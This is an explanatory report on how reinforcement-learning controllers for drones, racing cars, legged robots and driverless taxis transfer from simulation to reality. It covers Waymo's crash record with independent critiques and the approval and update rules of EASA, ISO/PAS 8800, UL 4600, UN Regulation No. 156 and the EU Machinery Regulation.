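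Even a change within the same simulator could make a policy fail much more often. A camera-based policy trained only on stationary gaps succeeded in 98.9% of flights through them, but in 6.6% of flights through moving gaps.

### Randomized physics and learned models

A common remedy for simulator errors is *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulated physics during training. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured its effect on small racing drones. They trained each policy with PPO for 100 million steps, or about 11.6 days of simulated flight, and then flew it three times for 12 seconds. The table gives the number of gates the smaller of their two drones passed per flight:

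| Variation in the physics | Simulated flights | Real flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 |
| Up to 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| Up to 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| Up to 30% | 41 | 37 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 42 | 31 |

The policy trained without variation earned the highest reward in simulation but failed almost immediately in reality, because it had learned to fly a simulated drone that differed slightly from the real one. With 10% variation, the real drone came within seven or eight gates of the simulated one, and with 30% variation, it came within four.

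Randomization changes the policy that training converges to. The best policy for many slightly different drones is a compromise, so it usually produces slower flight than the best policy for one drone whose physics are known exactly. Ferede and colleagues note that randomization can also lengthen training.

Another technique is to learn the simulator from data. The algorithm trains a network to predict what each action will lead to, then improves the policy on predicted experience, which reduces the number of real steps. The model must also become accurate, and the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors in situations with little data. *Dream to Fly* (2025) used a learned model to train a racing drone that steers by images. In the real-world test, the drone physically flew, but a computer generated the images it would have seen, so the test covered the physics of flight but not the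 camera.

### A racing car that scrapes the wall

A test with a one-tenth-scale racing car clearly showed the trade-off between performance and safety. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, by Hamilton, Musau and colleagues, compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, with imitation learning from a conventional program that follows the middle of the track. The policies controlled only the steering, using nine distance measurements, and the car's speed was set to a constant.

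In simulation, all four policies completed 30 runs on the training track without touching a wall. The researchers then froze them and gave each ten runs of up to 60 seconds on a real track:

| Policy | Average distance | Bumps per run | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.8 m | 4.7 | 0 |
| Imitation, trained on one track | 53.9 m | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, trained on three tracks | 5.8 m | 0 | 10 |
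| DDPG | 2.0 m | 0 | 10 |

SAC covered 15% more distance than the best imitation policy, but it repeatedly scraped along the wall. Hamilton and colleagues had counted such contact as a collision in simulation, but they allowed it on the real track because it did no damage and the racing rules permit it. If they had counted it as a collision there too, SAC would probably have failed every run.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each policy learned to do. The reward for SAC and DDPG counted only progress round the track, which favours cutting corners, while the imitated program stayed near the middle. The result therefore partly reflects a difference in goals. They suggest that a penalty for leaving the middle of the track might have made SAC safer.

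Longer training would not necessarily have helped. Reinforcement learning stopped once the car had completed two laps in ten consecutive tests, so the policy's performance may still have been changing. But the imitation policy trained on data from three simulated tracks crashed before finishing the first real turn, while the one trained on data from a single track never crashed. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the extra data made the policy overfit to the simulator.

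### What a few robots and short trials can establish

Small experiments can prove that something is possible and reveal large failures. Ten flights were enough to show that the drone's real success rate was below the 99.3% it achieved in its training simulator, because a drone with that success rate would fail two or more times in ten flights only about 0.2% of the time.

Learning experiments on physical robots are much weaker evidence of safety. Five training runs without a fall are compatible with falls in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. A robot arm that succeeds in 100 of 100 trials may still fail 3% of the time, which could be acceptable for inserting memory cards but not for moving among people. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone crossed three obstacle courses in five of five, five of six and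 four of six flights. The last course was the most crowded, but even if it were no harder than the first, two failures in the 11 flights on those courses would both occur on the last one 27% of the time.

The racing car's ten DDPG runs all ended after 2.00 metres, so they were nearly the same crash repeated ten times. Hamilton and colleagues tested the best of at least three seeds for each method, so the results show how the selected policies performed but not how reliably training produces a good one.

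Measuring that reliability on hardware would take a long time. A fair comparison of two algorithms can require 17 training runs of each, which would take 68 hours of supervised practice at two hours per run. For the timing belt, at six hours per run, it would take 204 hours.

Short experiments can't reveal slow deterioration either. The walking robot in the office trained for 20,000 steps, while the simulated ant's collapse began only after about 3 million.

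## Vehicles and robots in service and the rules for approving them

Commercial fleets have covered far more distance than any laboratory experiment, and some now run on software trained partly by reinforcement learning. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that record reflects a whole system that Waymo has changed many times, so we can infer little from it about whether any learned policy in the system had converged. Approval rules mostly concern the released product and how its maker controls later changes. The European aviation regulator's guidance comes closest to a test of convergence, but it does not cover reinforcement learning.

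### What three developers disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, using rewards and penalties, while a separate model called the Critic looks for poor driving. The trained networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce what a large "teacher" network does, and puts the student in the car.

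This makes convergence harder for outsiders to judge. Even if the teacher's policy had converged through reinforcement learning, the student would only approximate it and could make its own errors. Waymo does not disclose the algorithm, the reward, how long training lasts, or whether the student also learns by trial and error.

A separate validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. The layer resembles a shield, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it an AI-based system and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. Unlike a shield with a mathematical proof, the layer may depend on its own training. Waymo doesn't disclose which of the layer's decisions rely on learned networks and which on fixed rules.

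Both posts describe a cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and retrains the software on them, and the new version goes into service only after simulation tests and a safety review. This implies that the cars' networks stay frozen between releases, though neither post states it outright.

Tesla uses reinforcement learning in the main driving network of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that requires an attentive human driver. The release notes for version 14.3, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. Tesla used difficult examples from customers' cars to improve behaviour at complicated traffic lights and added rewards for what it calls proactive safety around small animals. The notes don't name the algorithm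 or give any measure of convergence. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) shows that the same line about reinforcement learning was still in the notes for version 14.3.4 in June, so readers can't tell from it how much retraining a particular version received.

The next major version of Tesla's FSD, version 15, reached early users in November 2026. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that its navigation learns from the routes other Teslas take, and that if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for the same speed camera, the car remembers that preference. Features like these could work from stored data while the network stays frozen, but Tesla hasn't clearly disclosed whether they work this way. Either way, a car's behaviour can change between software releases, so a safety test has to cover the stored data as well as the network.

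Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* gives the fullest account, for the four-legged robot Spot. Spot used to run dozens of copies of a conventional controller at once. Each copy predicted the result of a different sequence of steps, and a scoring function picked the best. Spot fell only once in hundreds of hours, but the method used a lot of computing power, and engineers who changed the scoring to fix one kind of fall risked causing another. Boston Dynamics switched to a learned policy for the part that was hard to program and kept the conventional, model-based controller for the part it handled well.

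The company trains and releases the policy in stages:

1. It runs more than a million simulations with varied stairs, terrain and friction.
2. It compares the new policy with the current controller in hundreds of simulated scenarios, to check that an improvement in one has not made others worse.
3. It installs the policy on an internal fleet of robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week.
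4. It recreates falls in simulation where it can, adds them to the training or test scenarios, and retrains.
5. It sends the policy to customers in a software update after thousands of hours of simulated and real operation.

This process doesn't need a proof of convergence, because falls are common enough to measure. If Spot fell once every 300 hours, robots in the internal fleet would fall about seven times a week. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but doesn't give a new figure. It doesn't describe any learning on customers' robots, which suggests that each policy stays fixed after release.

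### The record of the largest driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
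| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard calculation for rare events, and treat the human crash rate as known exactly, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published intervals for the first 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99%.

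The hardest part is estimating the human crash rate. Waymo starts from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for unreported crashes, because US estimates suggest that police never receive reports of 32% of injury crashes. If Waymo corrects for this by dividing the reported number by 0.68, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% without the correction. The figures for serious injuries and airbags include no such correction.

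The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, of which Waymo had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver has limited control over being hit from behind.

### Independent checks and criticism

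Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion with a smaller estimate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies must report many minor scrapes that ordinary drivers would not, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the official description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, they counted only 22% as reportable or possibly reportable.

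Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The same Poisson calculation gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75%, which doesn't account for any error in the researchers' judgements. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

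The San Francisco result is much less favorable to Waymo than the company's own figure of 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also used human crashes from the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. If those districts are more dangerous, the IIHS comparison makes Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. Waymo's result depends on how accurately it estimated the extra danger.

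The IIHS study supports Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often, but it doesn't provide a way to compare other fleets. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and other companies don't. Teoh and colleagues add that researchers can't keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow.

Another criticism, made in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), is that being safer than human drivers is still not good enough, given how dangerous US roads are. A benchmark without drunk or distracted drivers would be stricter, but Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021,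 so newer safety equipment doesn't explain most of the difference.

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The record also excludes freeways and covers cities with little snow.

Tesla's driverless service is far smaller than Waymo's. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in July, in *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026), that Tesla's taxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and that a Tesla executive called their safety record impeccable. Human drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance at the average rate in Waymo's areas, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 24% chance of having none. Nedelea notes that Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions with version 15 of the supervised system, without disclosing the starting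 figure.

### One record for many parts and versions

A car's crash rate doesn't measure how well its learned policy works by itself. Waymo's cars also rely on cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with lasers), detailed maps, the validation layer, and staff who can advise a car remotely in unusual situations. Suppose a planning network proposed a dangerous move once every 1,000 miles and the validation layer stopped all but one in 10,000 of those moves. The car would make a dangerous move only once every 10 million miles, even though its planner was poor. A car with an excellent planner can still hit a pedestrian that its sensors miss.

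Waymo also pools all driverless miles across many software releases, because dividing them into smaller groups would leave too few crashes in each. Nearly 80% of the miles date from after January 2025, so recent releases influence the average most.

There is much less evidence for any single release. From February 2025 to June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove an average of 12.6 million miles a month. The human rate for serious injuries in Waymo's areas is 0.21 per million miles, so a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A release that ran on the whole fleet for an average month would fall just short of that distance. A month is enough for injuries of any severity, because human drivers would have about 47 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars about eight.

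Waymo's advantage has changed little as its fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* recounts a comparison over the first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the current 82%. The methods differ somewhat, but the similarity is evidence that Waymo's retraining and testing have not made its cars much more dangerous over time. It isn't evidence of convergence, since two releases can have equal crash rates and still behave differently. A developer might also release a policy that was still improving because it already passed every test.

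### Accidents without a known link to learning

No published investigation appears to have established that a policy trained by reinforcement learning caused a road accident. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that ended whole driverless programmes, but the known causes of those crashes did not include such a policy.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. They concluded that the probable cause was the human safety operator's failure to watch the road. In 2023, a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The Cruise car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull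 over, dragging her along the road.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that learned policies are safe. Developers seldom disclose which decisions reinforcement learning has shaped, so an outside investigator may not know that a learned policy was involved. To establish the cause, the investigator would need the exact software version and the car's recorded data, and would have to replay the accident with only the policy changed. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. A collision like that could result from a planning error, a perception error, or a child appearing too late for any driver to stop.

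### Approval rules for learned controllers

No single rule covers every learned controller. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft, and two voluntary standards, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, address road vehicles. UN Regulation No. 156 controls software updates to vehicles in the EU and other countries that apply it. The EU Machinery Regulation covers most robots, but not cars. The evidence they call for differs:

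| Document | Status | Training | Frozen product | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, issue 2 (2024) | Non-binding | Stability and reproducibility | Stability and robustness | Excludes learning in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary | Data and development process | Tests and safety analysis | Monitoring and reassessment |
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Voluntary | Argument that the method is acceptable | Safety case for the whole vehicle | Changes must not undermine safety |
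| UN Regulation No. 156 | Law where it applies | None | Record of software versions | Assessment of each update |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Law from 20 January 2027 | Risks from any learning phase | Assessment before sale | Limits on self-made changes |

EASA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of stability. The applicant has to analyse whether the *learning algorithm* is stable, meaning that small disturbances in training don't lead to a very different model. These disturbances include replaced or noisy training examples, wrong labels and different random starting parameters. The applicant also has to show that the *trained model* is stable, meaning that a small change in its input doesn't cause a large change in its output.

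A developer could test the first kind of stability by training many times from different seeds. The industrial controllers that Gu and colleagues trained 50 times would do badly on such a test. Young and Sutton's example would pass, even though every run settled on the worse route.

The March 2024 guidance does not apply this test to reinforcement learning, which EASA deferred to a later issue. It covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. Part of the difficulty is probably that much of the guidance concerns the quality of a data set that engineers can examine before training, and reinforcement learning usually has no such data set. The guidance also covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them, which would exclude an aircraft that kept learning in flight. EASA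 began consulting in November 2025 on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to two established standards for road-vehicle safety. One covers faults such as a broken sensor, and the other covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The specification covers the choice of training data, the design and testing of the model, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. The developer has to combine evidence from these stages into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A learning curve could form part of that argument, but it couldn't replace tests of the finished system.

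UL 4600 is also built around an argument, known as a *safety case*. The company states why its vehicle is acceptably safe, supports each claim with evidence, and has an independent assessor check the reasoning. For machine learning, the argument must cover the training method, test results, and changes in behaviour after release. The company must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, whether a claim was mistaken. For example, if a safety case relied on a car braking for nearly every pedestrian at a crossing, the operator would track how often it failed to brake. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require a particular proof.

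This flexibility suits reinforcement learning, because a company can make a case for a frozen policy without showing that its training had converged. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. A weak argument about rare events may look convincing if it comes with millions of simulated miles and the assessor doesn't ask how well the simulator matches real driving.

### Control of updates and self-changing machines

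UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to vehicles after approval. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing these updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must check whether it affects any approved system and, if so, whether that approval needs to be extended. The manufacturer must also keep records that identify the software in each type of vehicle.

It is hard to determine how much an update to a learned policy affects. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to the parking function does not affect motorway driving, but a retrained network may behave differently anywhere. If Tesla retrained its network on small animals, for instance, it would also have to check that the car's response to cyclists had not worsened. The regulation requires an assessment but doesn't prescribe a statistical test for this problem.

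US federal law doesn't require approval before a new car or software version goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and the road safety agency NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required crash reports for automated vehicles, mainly to find such defects. The agency may therefore get evidence about a learned policy only after a crash.

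The EU Machinery Regulation deals more directly with machines that change themselves. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, so the older law still governs robots sold in December 2026. The new regulation covers many kinds of industrial and service robots and has special provisions for "self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover how the machine could foreseeably change after sale, including during any learning phase. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. Its safety functions must stay within limits the maker sets in advance.

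The regulation also requires machines to allow data on safety-related decisions to be stored for a year, and the versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. Those records would help an investigator determine which policy a robot was using when someone got hurt.

An outside body has to assess a self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If the lobby robot uses a learned policy to choose routes and a conventional shield to prevent collisions, the shield performs the safety function, so the learned policy might not need outside assessment. If the maker removed the shield and relied on the policy to avoid people, the policy would take over that function. Makers therefore have a practical reason, as well as technical ones, to keep learning separate from the safety system.

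However, the regulation's definitions leave unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen policy, meaning one that learned before sale and then stopped changing. Read narrowly, these provisions would not apply to a frozen policy because it no longer evolves, but on a broader reading they would, because machine learning produced its behaviour and its maker can't fully explain it. The choice matters for Spot and similar robots, whose makers appear to release frozen policies and replace them through updates.
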